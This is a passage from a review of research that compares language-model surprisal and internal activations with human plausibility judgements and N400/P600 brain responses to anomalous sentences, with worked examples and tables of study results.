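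False premises give a better test. In one example, "Valletta" had a surprisal of 0.16 after "The capital of Malta is". The surprisal rose to 2.5 when the text first stated that the capital of Malta was Brasília, and to 12.8 when "since" and "therefore" linked that premise to the sentence. The probabilities depended on the premise as well as on stored facts, and the premise had a much larger effect when the link was explicit.

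Models had more trouble with simple stories about people in rooms. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", a Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal, although John can't be in both places. The same model answered correctly when asked directly whether the two statements conflicted. Shi and colleagues attribute the low surprisal to association between words. Another explanation is that writers rarely say the same thing twice, so a second sentence about John is more likely to give a new location than to repeat "bedroom". But avoiding repetition can't explain the model's other error. After a statement that John was not in the kitchen, it still gave "kitchen" a low surprisal in the statement that he was, even when "since" and "therefore" linked the two.

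### Newer models and competing alternatives

*Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) suggests that some differences between probability and human judgement will remain even in very good predictors. Liu and colleagues tested nine Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. Without any special context, the models could tell a plausible ending, such as a person digging a hole with a shovel, from an implausible one, such as a person digging it with a fork. The researchers then introduced the digger as either a boring person or a surprising one. Earlier experiments had found that if the person is surprising, people tend to read about the fork more easily than about the shovel by the end of the sentence.

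The models gave "fork" a higher probability when Mary was a surprising person, as they should have, but "shovel" remained much more probable. The same was true of the other contexts in the study, including one in which Mary described a dream.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of alternatives. A surprising person might dig with a fork, a hat, a frying pan or countless other things. Suppose a model gives unusual tools a combined probability of 80% and a shovel 10%. If 100 unusual tools share the 80% equally, each has a probability of 0.8%, so "shovel" is still more than 12 times as probable as "fork". A reader can find "fork" fitting without having guessed that exact tool.

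The argument partly explains the models' failure on the parking ticket. Thousands of people could conceivably have issued it, so "explorer" should have a very low probability. But "brake" should have an even lower one, because a brake couldn't have issued the ticket. Competition between possible words doesn't explain why "brake" scored higher than "explorer", which is probably an effect of topic.

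Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did reproduce the human pattern when Liu and colleagues asked for explicit judgements, but only if the context contained an obvious cue such as the word "surprising". Researchers can also ask for such judgements from models whose probabilities they cannot access. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge events that differed only in who performed the action. For example, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina might be catching a soccer ball on a soccer field. The events were meant to range from clearly plausible to clearly implausible.

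Only GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But even the best model correctly classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible events, such as the one about the hockey player. The eight psycholinguistics students who rated the sentences also disagreed most about events near the boundary between plausible and implausible, so the models' errors there can't all come from a lack of world knowledge.

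## Comparing model predictions with human brain responses

Researchers can also compare a model's surprisal with the brain's response to the same word. The comparison is most useful for sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring", where readers' N400 doesn't reflect the judgement they reach a moment later. A model's surprisal may resemble the N400, the later judgement or neither.

### The method

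Researchers give the model each sentence from a published experiment up to the critical word, and record that word's surprisal. The simplest test is whether surprisal differs between the same conditions as the N400, and in the same direction. Michaelov and Bergen did this for eleven experiments with two recurrent networks, an older type of language model that updates a summary of the text after every word. In most cases the differences matched. For example, in sentences about whom prosecutors accuse, "sheriffs" had a higher surprisal than "defendants". But when the sentence began with "few" instead of "most", readers' N400 to "defendants" was larger, while the word's surprisal did not change significantly in either network.

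A regression is more demanding, because it has to predict the size of each individual response. In simplified form:

N400 = b₀ + b₁ × surprisal + b₂ × frequency + b₃ × neighbours + adjustments + noise

Here N400 is the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appears, and "neighbours" is the number of words that differ from it by one letter. The adjustments allow for differences between participants, sentences, words and electrodes. Since the N400 is a negative voltage, b₁ should be negative. The researcher fits the regression with and without surprisal to see how much surprisal improves the fit.

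### Early tests on BERT

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on sentences from three experiments in which the N400 was insensitive to something that people take into account when they have time. Two were Chow and colleagues' experiment on waitresses and customers and Fischler and colleagues' experiment on sparrows and vehicles. In the third, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing that "lipstick". "Mascara" and "bracelet" are both wrong, but "mascara" produces a smaller N400 because it belongs to the same category as "lipstick".

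The table shows how often the larger of two BERT models (340 million parameters) gave the right combination the higher probability. In the last column, the difference also had to exceed 0.01.

| Comparison | Higher probability | Higher by more than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| "Lipstick" against "mascara" and "bracelet" | 79% | 59% |
| "Served" after "which customer the waitress had" against "which waitress the customer had" | 86% | 43% |
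| "A robin is a bird" against "A robin is a tree" | 100% | 100% |
| "A robin is not a tree" against "A robin is not a bird" | 0% | 0% |

Negation did not affect BERT's predictions, much as it did not affect the N400. BERT was more sensitive than the N400 to reversed roles, though its top prediction was still "served" when the customer would have been the one serving. On the lipstick items, its first choice was the expected word in 35% of cases, but only 17% when Ettinger shuffled the words of the opening sentence. The model had therefore used word order, but it still got some shuffled items right because a single word was enough to predict the answer, such as "touchdown" for "football".

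BERT handled negation much better in a small set of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger BERT model gave the true ending the higher probability in all the natural negative sentences, but in none of the less natural ones, such as those denying that vitamins are good. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in the training text. BERT dates from 2018, so its failures show little about current models, but later researchers have continued to test models on sentences where the N400 and people's considered judgements differ.

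### How much of the N400 surprisal explains

Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) asked in *Strong Prediction* whether a single measure could explain several known influences on the N400. They recorded the brain responses of 50 people reading 125 sentence beginnings, such as "It's hard to admit when one is", each with four possible endings.

| Ending | Average cloze probability | Average implausibility (1 to 5) | N400 |
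|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 50% | 1.4 | Smallest |
| incorrect | 2% | 1.5 | Almost as small |
| lonely | 2% | 1.5 | Larger |
| screened | 0% | 4.3 | Largest |

Cloze probability can't explain why "incorrect" produces a smaller N400 than "lonely", since the two kinds of ending were equally rare in people's completions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, assigned them different surprisals. GPT-3 surprisal also improved the regression fit more than any other single measure, with a chi-squared of 127, compared with 115 for human plausibility ratings, 32 for cloze probability, and 31 and 49 for two measures of how similar the word was to its context. Once the regression included surprisal, adding similarity or plausibility didn't improve the fit further.

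Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the effects of expectation, plausibility and similarity can all be explained by how predictable a word is. However, GPT-3 surprisal correlated at 0.85 with the implausibility ratings and more moderately with similarity, so it is not a pure measure of prediction. It may predict brain responses well because it combines several influences that the brain handles separately. The experiment also used only one type of implausible ending, so it couldn't show what happens when a word is closely related to its context but implausible.

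The finding that similarity adds nothing may also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*, Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) tried ten measures on recordings from 56 people reading Dutch texts. Only measures that represented the context as a whole, instead of averaging or comparing separate words, reliably explained both the N400 and reading times beyond what predictability explained.

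The relation between surprisal and the N400 is not linear either. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* compared 30 combinations of language models and datasets. In 27 of them, surprisal raised to the power of 0.6 accounted for all the variation that surprisal and raw probability explained together. With this exponent, an increase from 16 to 20 bits has about half the effect of an increase from 2 to 6 bits. Replacing an unlikely word with an absurd one therefore changes the N400 less than replacing an expected word with a mildly surprising one. This fits the earlier finding that an anomaly does not itself make the response larger.

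### Models and the amorous peanut

In Nieuwland and Van Berkum's experiment, people who had heard a story about an amorous peanut showed a smaller N400 to "in love" than to "salted". The usual explanation is that listeners build a mental model of the story and update the peanut's properties in it. In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested whether language statistics alone could produce the same effect by giving the original 60 Dutch stories to six Dutch language models.

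When the models saw only the last sentence, all six assigned lower surprisal to the ordinary description, such as "salted". When they saw the full story, this difference disappeared in four models and reversed in both versions of GPT-2, as it had in people.

Michaelov and colleagues then tried a much simpler method using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word occurs with. They averaged the vectors of all the words in the story and measured how far the average was from the vector for "in love" or "salted". This method ignores word order and cannot represent what is true of the peanut. Even so, two of the three sets of vectors produced the full reversal. The story's love-related words can therefore be enough to produce the effect, so finding the effect in a language model does not show that the model treats the peanut as a living thing.

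Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, ran several related experiments in English on ten models with up to 30 billion parameters. In one, a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar that has survived a boating accident. The surprisal of "oar" was very high at first but dropped steeply by the third mention. By then, people's N400s to "oar" and "sailor" were indistinguishable, but all but the largest models still gave "oar" a higher surprisal. Repetition could explain the drop, since language models readily copy words from earlier in a text, but the models also adapted to words that had not yet appeared in the story. At the end of a story about a diamond that eats erasers and sings, "foolish" had a lower surprisal than "valuable", and the large models showed this pattern in over 90% of the stories.

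To reduce the help from context, Hanna and colleagues wrote 10,000 sentence beginnings with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the model's predictions for the next word with its predictions after a human subject, as in "The woman began to". The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

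D(A ‖ O) = Σ A(w) × log(A(w) ÷ O(w))

A(w) is the probability of word w after the human subject, O(w) is its probability after the talking chair, and the sum runs over all possible next words. In every model, the predictions were closer to those for a human after the talking chair than after "The chair began to". After a kilt "commented and started to", for example, one model's top prediction was "walk", but after a telephone "sighed and began to", it was "ring".

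A single verb is a much weaker clue than a whole story, but a model could still use it to predict "walk" or "laugh", because these words often follow "commented", without representing the kilt as alive. Hanna and colleagues accept that such tests can't show how a model adapts. They also collected no human responses to the short sentences, so nobody knows how far these would shift people's expectations.

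### Leaving the restaurant

In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) tested models on the case that *Strong Prediction* left out, where an unexpected word is closely related to its context. They used three German experiments. One, by Delogu and colleagues, had passages like those below, each followed by "Before long, he opened the menu".

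| First sentence | Is "menu" related? | Is "menu" expected? | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant. | Yes | Yes | Smaller | Smaller |
| John left the restaurant. | Yes | No | Smaller | Larger |
| John entered the apartment. | No | No | Larger | Larger |

The P600 results take into account the overlap between the two responses, since a large N400 can partly hide the positive shift that follows it. Readers' N400s did not differ between entering and leaving the restaurant, but their P600s did. No single number per word can reproduce both patterns, because it would have to be the same in the first two rows to match the N400 and different to match the P600. Ideal surprisal should match the P600 pattern here, since people rarely open a menu after leaving a restaurant.

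The surprisals of actual models fell between the two. Krieger and colleagues found that association lowered the surprisal of unexpected words, especially in smaller models. Surprisal could therefore explain part of the N400 pattern, but it still rose for related words where readers' N400s did not. The influence of association also made surprisal a poor match for the P600. In an earlier conference version, Krieger and Brouwer reported that surprisal captured the P600 effects of violating a selectional restriction, but missed gradual changes in the size of the P600 and the effects of subtler violations of how events usually go.

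*Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* also reports mismatches: surprisal predicts too large an effect for some anomalies and too small an effect for others, including problems with event structure and errors in word endings. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* concludes that surprisal predicts responses to who did what to whom only if researchers add a separate preference for agents, the participants who act.

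### Splitting surprisal in two

One response is to keep surprisal as the measure of total effort but divide it between the two brain responses. Li and Futrell do this with a formula for the shallow representation that, in their theory, readers form first. If the word on the page is x and the context is c, the probability that the reader's shallow representation is some word w is:

p(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) × e^(−λ × d(w, x))

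The symbol ∝ means that the values must be rescaled to add up to 1. The first factor, p₀, is the probability of w before the reader sees the word. Li and Futrell take this probability from GPT-2. The distance d(w, x) combines differences in spelling and in meaning. The number λ determines how much information the reader takes from the page. At λ = 0 the reader ignores the word, and at very high values the reader always recognises it correctly.

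The surprisal of x then has two parts:

surprisal(x) = D(p ‖ p₀) + [surprisal(x) − D(p ‖ p₀)]

D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here from the reader's expectations to the shallow representation. Li and Futrell call this divergence shallow surprisal and propose that the N400 is proportional to it. The part in square brackets is deep surprisal, the remaining effort of getting to the word actually printed, and the P600 should be proportional to it.

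Take the sentence "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". The following numbers are invented. Suppose that "anecdote" has a probability of 1/2 in advance and "antidote" 1/65,536, which is a surprisal of 16 bits. To keep the arithmetic short, these are the only two candidates, only spelling counts, and each changed letter divides a candidate's weight by 128. "Anecdote" becomes "antidote" by changing two letters, so the weights are:

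- "Anecdote": 1/2 × 1/128² = 1/32,768
- "Antidote": 1/65,536 × 1 = 1/65,536

After rescaling, the shallow representation is "anecdote" with probability 2/3 and "antidote" with probability 1/3. The two parts of the surprisal are therefore:

shallow = 2/3 × log₂(2/3 ÷ 1/2) + 1/3 × log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/65,536) ≈ 0.3 + 4.8 = 5.1 bits

deep = 16 − 5.1 = 10.9 bits

The same calculation for the other endings in this experiment, again with 16 bits for each odd one, gives the following results.

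| Ending | Total | Shallow (N400) | Deep (P600) | Effect in readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anecdote | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | None (control) |
| anecdotes | 16 | 1.0 | 15.0 | P600 |
| antidote | 16 | 5.1 | 10.9 | Reduced N400 and a P600 |
| hearse | 16 | 16.0 | 0.0 | N400 |

The three odd endings have the same total surprisal, but the split differs among them. "Anecdotes" is so close to the expected word that the reader almost certainly takes it for "anecdote" at first. "Hearse" is so unlike the expected word that the reader has to deal with the anomaly at once.

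*A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (Li and Futrell, 2022) presents an earlier version of the theory, with a similar division of surprisal into an early and a later part. Li and Futrell tested this division on recordings from the experiment with these sentences. The later part predicted the size of the P600 (t = 3.64), but undivided surprisal did not (t = 0.20). The division helped much less for the N400, which undivided surprisal already predicted well (t = −5.76, compared with −6.57 for the early part).

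The fit depends on λ, which the theory doesn't fix in advance. Li and Futrell had to set it very high in 2022 because GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "anecdotes" a lower surprisal than the senseless endings. A lower value matched the N400 for "antidote" better. It is also unclear how the formula above would handle the restaurant example. Nothing about the word "menu" suggests a misreading, so the reader would have to correct "left" to "entered", several words earlier. The 2022 theory allows for errors in earlier words, but Li and Futrell generated alternatives only for the critical word when they tested it.

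### Do better models fit better?

*So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) summarises earlier studies in which models that were better at predicting text also gave a better fit to the N400. But in 2023, Oh and Schuler found that the fit to reading times improves with model size only up to a point and then gets worse, as Cotterell (2026) recounts in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*. Later studies found the same decline in four families of models, and in the fit to brain scans that measure blood flow.

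Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer an explanation. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to prepare each eye movement in advance. It often decides when to leave a word while still processing the previous one, which is too early for the full context to have much influence. Reading times should therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, these two statistics correlated with reading times better than statistics based on longer sequences. The Pythia models also matched reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled such statistics.

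These findings concern ordinary texts and eye movements, so they don't show that better models fit the N400 worse. For anomalous sentences, whether better models fit worse probably depends on the sentence. Hanna and colleagues' larger models adapted to the talking oar more like people do. But if larger models rely less on association, as Krieger and colleagues' results suggest, they should assign "menu" a higher surprisal after John has left the restaurant. Their surprisal would then match the P600 more closely and the N400 less closely, even if they were better models of language.

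### What a match shows

A match between a model's predictions and the brain's N400 pattern is weak evidence for the shared mechanisms that Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2022. They argued that models and brains both predict the next word before it appears, measure the error afterwards and represent words according to their context. GPT-2 and an average of word vectors compute very different things, yet both reproduced the reversal in the peanut story, so the pattern isn't enough to tell which kind of computation the brain performs.

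If a model trained only on text reproduces a human effect, prediction from text is enough to produce it. The effect alone is then not evidence that people needed anything more, such as experience of the physical world. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* uses models as a baseline in this way, with the N400 as one of its cases. People may still use physical experience, but researchers need a different experiment to show that.

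Cotterell makes a more basic objection to treating a match as support for surprisal theory, the claim that processing difficulty rises in proportion to surprisal. For any pattern of difficulty d, one can construct a language model q that fits it perfectly:

q(w | c) = e^(−d(w | c)) ÷ Z(c)

Z(c) is the sum of e^(−d) over all possible next words, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The negative logarithm of a word's probability is its surprisal, d(w | c) + log Z(c), which is the difficulty plus a constant for that context. Suppose readers found "hearse" easy, with a difficulty of 1, and "anecdote" hard, with a difficulty of 3. If these were the only two words, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. Their surprisals, using natural logarithms, would be 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by exactly 2, as the difficulties do, so surprisal theory would pass the test even though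 the readers' behaviour was bizarre.

The theory therefore makes no testable prediction until researchers specify which language model it refers to, and they must choose it without using the data they want to explain. Researchers had long assumed that the right model was the one that best predicts text. In Cotterell's view, the reading-time results count against that assumption. He would instead derive the model from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

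Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, add that researchers shouldn't treat different models as interchangeable. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa on about 3,000 sentence beginnings that people had completed. Pythia's and GPT-2's probabilities correlated at 0.92, but the models arrived at them differently. No model's correlation with cloze probability exceeded 0.46. Agreement was weakest for improbable words, a particular problem for research on anomalies.

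This criticism applies most strongly to studies that try dozens of models and report the one that fits best. *Strong Prediction* is less open to it because GPT-3 learned from text, not from brain recordings. But Michaelov and colleagues chose a large model partly because such models had fitted earlier human data well. A researcher who names the model before examining the recordings and then tests it on new sentences can at least find out if the prediction is wrong.

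## Looking for anomaly signals inside the model

Even when a language model gives an impossible sentence the higher probability, as with the brake that issued a parking ticket, its internal states may contain a signal that the sentence is impossible. Anyone who can download the model can look for that signal.

### Layers, activations and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer combines information from other tokens and adds the result to the token's own vector. The numbers at a given layer are called activations.

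In a model that predicts from left to right, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The laptop bought the teacher", for example, the activations at the second "the" cannot reflect the word "teacher". Researchers therefore usually measure at the last word or the full stop, where the activations can reflect the whole sentence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations. For anomalies it can take this form:

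P(anomalous) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit w and b on labelled sentences, then test the probe on other sentences. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures only how far along that direction a sentence's activations lie. Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself. It can also score well by exploiting noise when the activations contain no relevant information, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

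### Distance from normal text

The 2021 study by Li and colleagues did without labelled anomalies. They ran 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus through twelve-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. At every layer they fitted a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in 768 dimensions, to the activations of all the tokens. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how far they vary together. The distance d of a new token's activations y from normal text is given by:

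d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a token's activations are from the mean, in units of normal variation. Suppose there were two independent activations with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A token 10 above the mean on only the first would be at a distance of 1, which is unremarkable, while a token 10 above the mean on only the second would be at a distance of 10. A token's anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density, which equals ½d² plus a constant, where d is the distance. A sentence's score is the sum over its tokens.

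Li and colleagues applied this to twelve sets of sentence pairs. For each set and layer, they averaged the differences in score between anomalous and normal sentences, then divided by the standard deviation of those differences. RoBERTa gave the clearest results.

| Kind of anomaly | Example | Layers with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The cats won't eating the food | From layer 3 or 4 |
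| Semantic | The plane laughed on the runway | From about layer 9 |
| Commonsense | The customer served the waitress | None |

Semantic anomalies like "The pilot amazed the airplane" are an exception, because they produced a difference as early as grammatical errors did. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors produced a clear difference. The finding that grammar comes before meaning is therefore based on one model out of three. Li and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a few experiments, noting that a similar division between the N400 and the P600 did not hold up.

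The score also depends on word frequency. In the lower layers of all three models, rare tokens lay far from the centre of the distribution whether or not they fitted the sentence. The effect faded in higher layers. A difference between two sentences' scores in a lower layer may therefore mean only that one sentence contains a rarer word.

RoBERTa may have had information about the commonsense anomalies. For sentences about prosecutors accusing defendants or sheriffs, its probabilities favoured the typical target in 94% of pairs, while the Gaussian score was at chance. One likely reason is that the Gaussian score measures how unusual the activations are overall, so a small but meaningful difference along one direction in the 768-dimensional space can barely change the score. A researcher with labelled examples can search for that direction.

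### Probing Phi-2 layer by layer

For *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Phi-2, a left-to-right model with 2.7 billion parameters. Their 1,520 labelled sentences followed a template, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended in an impossible object such as "sunlight".

They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms (normal sentences flagged as anomalous) as the threshold varies. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three anomalous sentences scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The anomalous sentence scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about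 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing layers.

In Phi-2, the AUC was reliably above 0.5 only in layers 18 to 30, and it peaked at 0.723 in layer 22. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou see a loose parallel with human reading, in which people are thought to work out a sentence's grammar before noticing that it makes no sense. But all their sentences are grammatical, so the experiment can't show whether Phi-2 processes grammar first. They also tested only one model.

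The probe is unusually restricted because its only input is the average of all the activation values for all the tokens in the sentence. In a left-to-right model, the activations for "The baker near the school bakes" are identical whether the next word is "bread" or "sunlight". Only the activations for the last noun and the full stop can differ, and the average mixes them with those of six words that contain no information about the anomaly. Positive and negative values can also cancel out. The AUC of 0.723 is therefore probably well below what a normal probe could reach in the same model. For the same reason, the lack of a signal before layer 18 is only weak evidence that the early layers contain no information about the anomaly.

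The choice of nouns, on the other hand, could make the signal look more meaningful than it is. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou generated the sentences from a list that gives each profession an expected object and an impossible one. Words such as "sunlight", "gravity" and "whispers" seem to appear only in anomalous sentences, so the probe may be responding to the nouns alone. The early layers, which are closest to the words themselves, show no signal, and this counts against the simplest version of that explanation. But later layers could still encode that "gravity" is abstract, regardless of the verb.

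Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also measured how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the main directions in the data. The ratio is 2 if two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and about 1.2 if one of the two has nine times the variance of the other. The anomalous sentences occupied slightly more dimensions than the normal ones in layers 1 to 6, by 1.9 at most, and slightly fewer in layers after 12. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the network spreads its activity while it integrates conflicting cues and then settles on one interpretation. The early difference might also arise simply because the impossible nouns are more varied than the expected ones.

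### Averaging the difference between two categories

The most informative study of this kind so far avoids several of these problems. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used the items from *Shades of Zero*, with their four kinds of ending. They gave a model both sentences of a pair, such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire.", and recorded the activations at the full stop. Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what the two sentences have in common, such as the topic of cold drinks. What remains includes the difference in plausibility and everything else that distinguishes "ice" from "fire". Averaging over many pairs reduces the differences that are peculiar to particular words and keeps those that recur. Lepori and colleagues call the result a modal difference vector:

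v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the activations for the two categories. To classify a new pair, the researcher calculates the dot product of v with each sentence's activations. The sentence with the larger result belongs to the first category.

The following example uses invented activations with only two numbers each.

| Action | Probable ending | Impossible ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
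| Chilled a drink using | ice: (5, 3) | fire: (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Built a bridge out of | steel: (1, 4) | soup: (2, 0) | (−1, 4) |
| Baked a cake inside | an oven: (3, 5) | a freezer: (0, 2) | (3, 3) |

The average of the three differences is v = (1, 3). The first number in the activations varies mostly with the action, so its differences partly cancel, whereas the second is higher for the probable ending every time. Now take a new pair, "Someone cleaned a car" with activations (2, 4) and "Someone cleaned a cloud" with (6, 1):

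car: 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14

cloud: 1 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 9

The method correctly picks the car as the probable one, even though the cloud sentence has the higher first number.

Lepori and colleagues built a separate vector for each pair of categories. They chose the layer for each vector by cross-validation, building vectors from four fifths of the items and testing them on the rest. They compared the vectors with sentence probabilities, random directions, and principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text. They tested eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

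### Do the vectors transfer?

The sentences used to make the vectors share a format, and their impossible endings all break physical laws, so high accuracy on more sentences of the same type would be weak evidence. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested the vectors, unchanged, on sentences from three other studies. One set includes biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. The other two contain violations of animacy, whereas the inconceivable sentences used to make the vectors all misplace abstract nouns, such as "sigh".

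In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probabilities on every distinction the new sentences could test. They separated even the hardest pair, improbable and impossible events, with roughly 85% accuracy, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026).

Two groups of pairs were designed to be especially difficult. In one, the senseless sentence fits the topic better than the unlikely one. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is senseless, though "microscope" suits the topic, while replacing "microscope" with "traveler" makes the sentence merely unlikely. Probabilities systematically failed on these pairs, as Michaelov and colleagues had found, but the difference vectors reliably separated the senseless sentences from the unlikely ones. In the other group, the two sentences contain the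 same words in a different order, as in the example of the teacher and the laptop. Vectors and probabilities both did well on these pairs.

The two groups are more convincing together than either would be alone. A direction that depended only on whether the last noun was a person would classify the traveler and microscope sentences correctly. Principal components of ordinary text also did well on that group, so success there doesn't require a direction specific to plausibility. But "The laptop bought the teacher" ends with a person and "The teacher bought the laptop" does not, so the same shortcut would fail on the reordered pairs, as the principal components did. The argument isn't conclusive, because the two results come from different vectors. The microscope pairs compare inconceivable sentences with improbable ones, and the laptop pairs compare them with probable ones, although both vectors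 used the same inconceivable sentences.

Results were worse and less consistent in models below 2 billion parameters. In these models, probabilities separated probable from inconceivable sentences better than the vectors did, which suggests that the models have no single direction covering both abstract nouns and violations of animacy. The threshold is approximate because it is based on six models below it and five above. Four of the six are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so age and training data may explain part of the gap. All of today's leading models are above the threshold.

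### The order in which distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues also compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, and early stages of training with later stages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The distinctions appeared in much the same order each time:

1. Inconceivable events from all the others.
2. Probable from impossible events.
3. Probable from improbable events.
4. Improbable from impossible events.

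Hu and colleagues had found a similar order in surprisal during training, probably because models learn broad patterns before detailed ones. Younger children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

Hu and colleagues found that surprisal did not separate the categories much better in large models than in small ones, but the models' internal distinctions between the categories improved considerably with size. Probabilities alone would not have revealed that improvement.

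### Uncertain cases

People sometimes disagree about whether an event, such as cleaning the floor with a hat, is improbable or impossible. If a model's activations contain graded information about plausibility, sentences people disagree about should fall between the clear cases.

To test this, Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by three numbers, its positions along the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable vectors. They trained a logistic regression on all but one sentence, used it to predict what proportion of people chose each category for the sentence left out, and repeated this for every sentence. For comparison, they trained another regression on sentence probabilities. The table shows some results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in a task where adults judged whether an event was possible.

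| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from probability barely change between cleaning a car and cleaning a cloud, but the predictions from the vectors nearly match the human responses. In the three sentences about staying awake, only the unit of time changes, and the predictions fall from 94% to 67% to 25%. Lepori and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, but the vectors also fitted the responses better than the alternatives across three complete datasets. Three random directions or three principal components did worse, so having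 three numbers instead of one can't explain the advantage.

The regression learned from human responses to the other sentences, including similar ones such as "clean a road", so these percentages did not come from the model alone. The result shows that a simple formula can recover human judgements from the model's activations. According to Brown University, Michael Lepori describes the findings as evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The findings are also consistent with a weaker claim, that the model has learned from text which kinds of events people treat as possible.

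Lepori and colleagues next compared positions along the vectors with human ratings of the same sentences to find out what the vectors measure. Positions along the probable–improbable vector mainly followed how likely people thought the events were. Positions along the impossible–inconceivable vector followed how easily people could picture a sentence and how much it made them think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to decide whether an event is impossible or inconceivable.

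A simpler explanation for the model's side of this result is that the vector tracks only how concrete a noun is. All the inconceivable sentences used to build it have an abstract noun, such as "sigh" or "yesterday", where the impossible ones have a concrete noun, so such a vector would show the same correlations. The transfer tests can't rule this out. The impossible–inconceivable vector is the one that Lepori and colleagues could not test on other material, because none of the three new datasets contained both kinds of sentence.

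### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

These experiments leave out logical impossibility. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases. Some were contradictions, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Others were paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false", or open puzzles, such as whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Each case also had a coherent control on the same topic, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle".

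When Lee asked Gemma to classify the statements, it gave the intended label to 47 of the 85. It called 58 of them paradoxes, including half of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. In all, Gemma accepted only 7 of the coherent statements. If the task is only to separate coherent statements from the rest, its accuracy of 82% looks respectable, but rejecting everything would have scored 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, is a fairer measure:

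(92.6% + 41.2%) ÷ 2 = 66.9%

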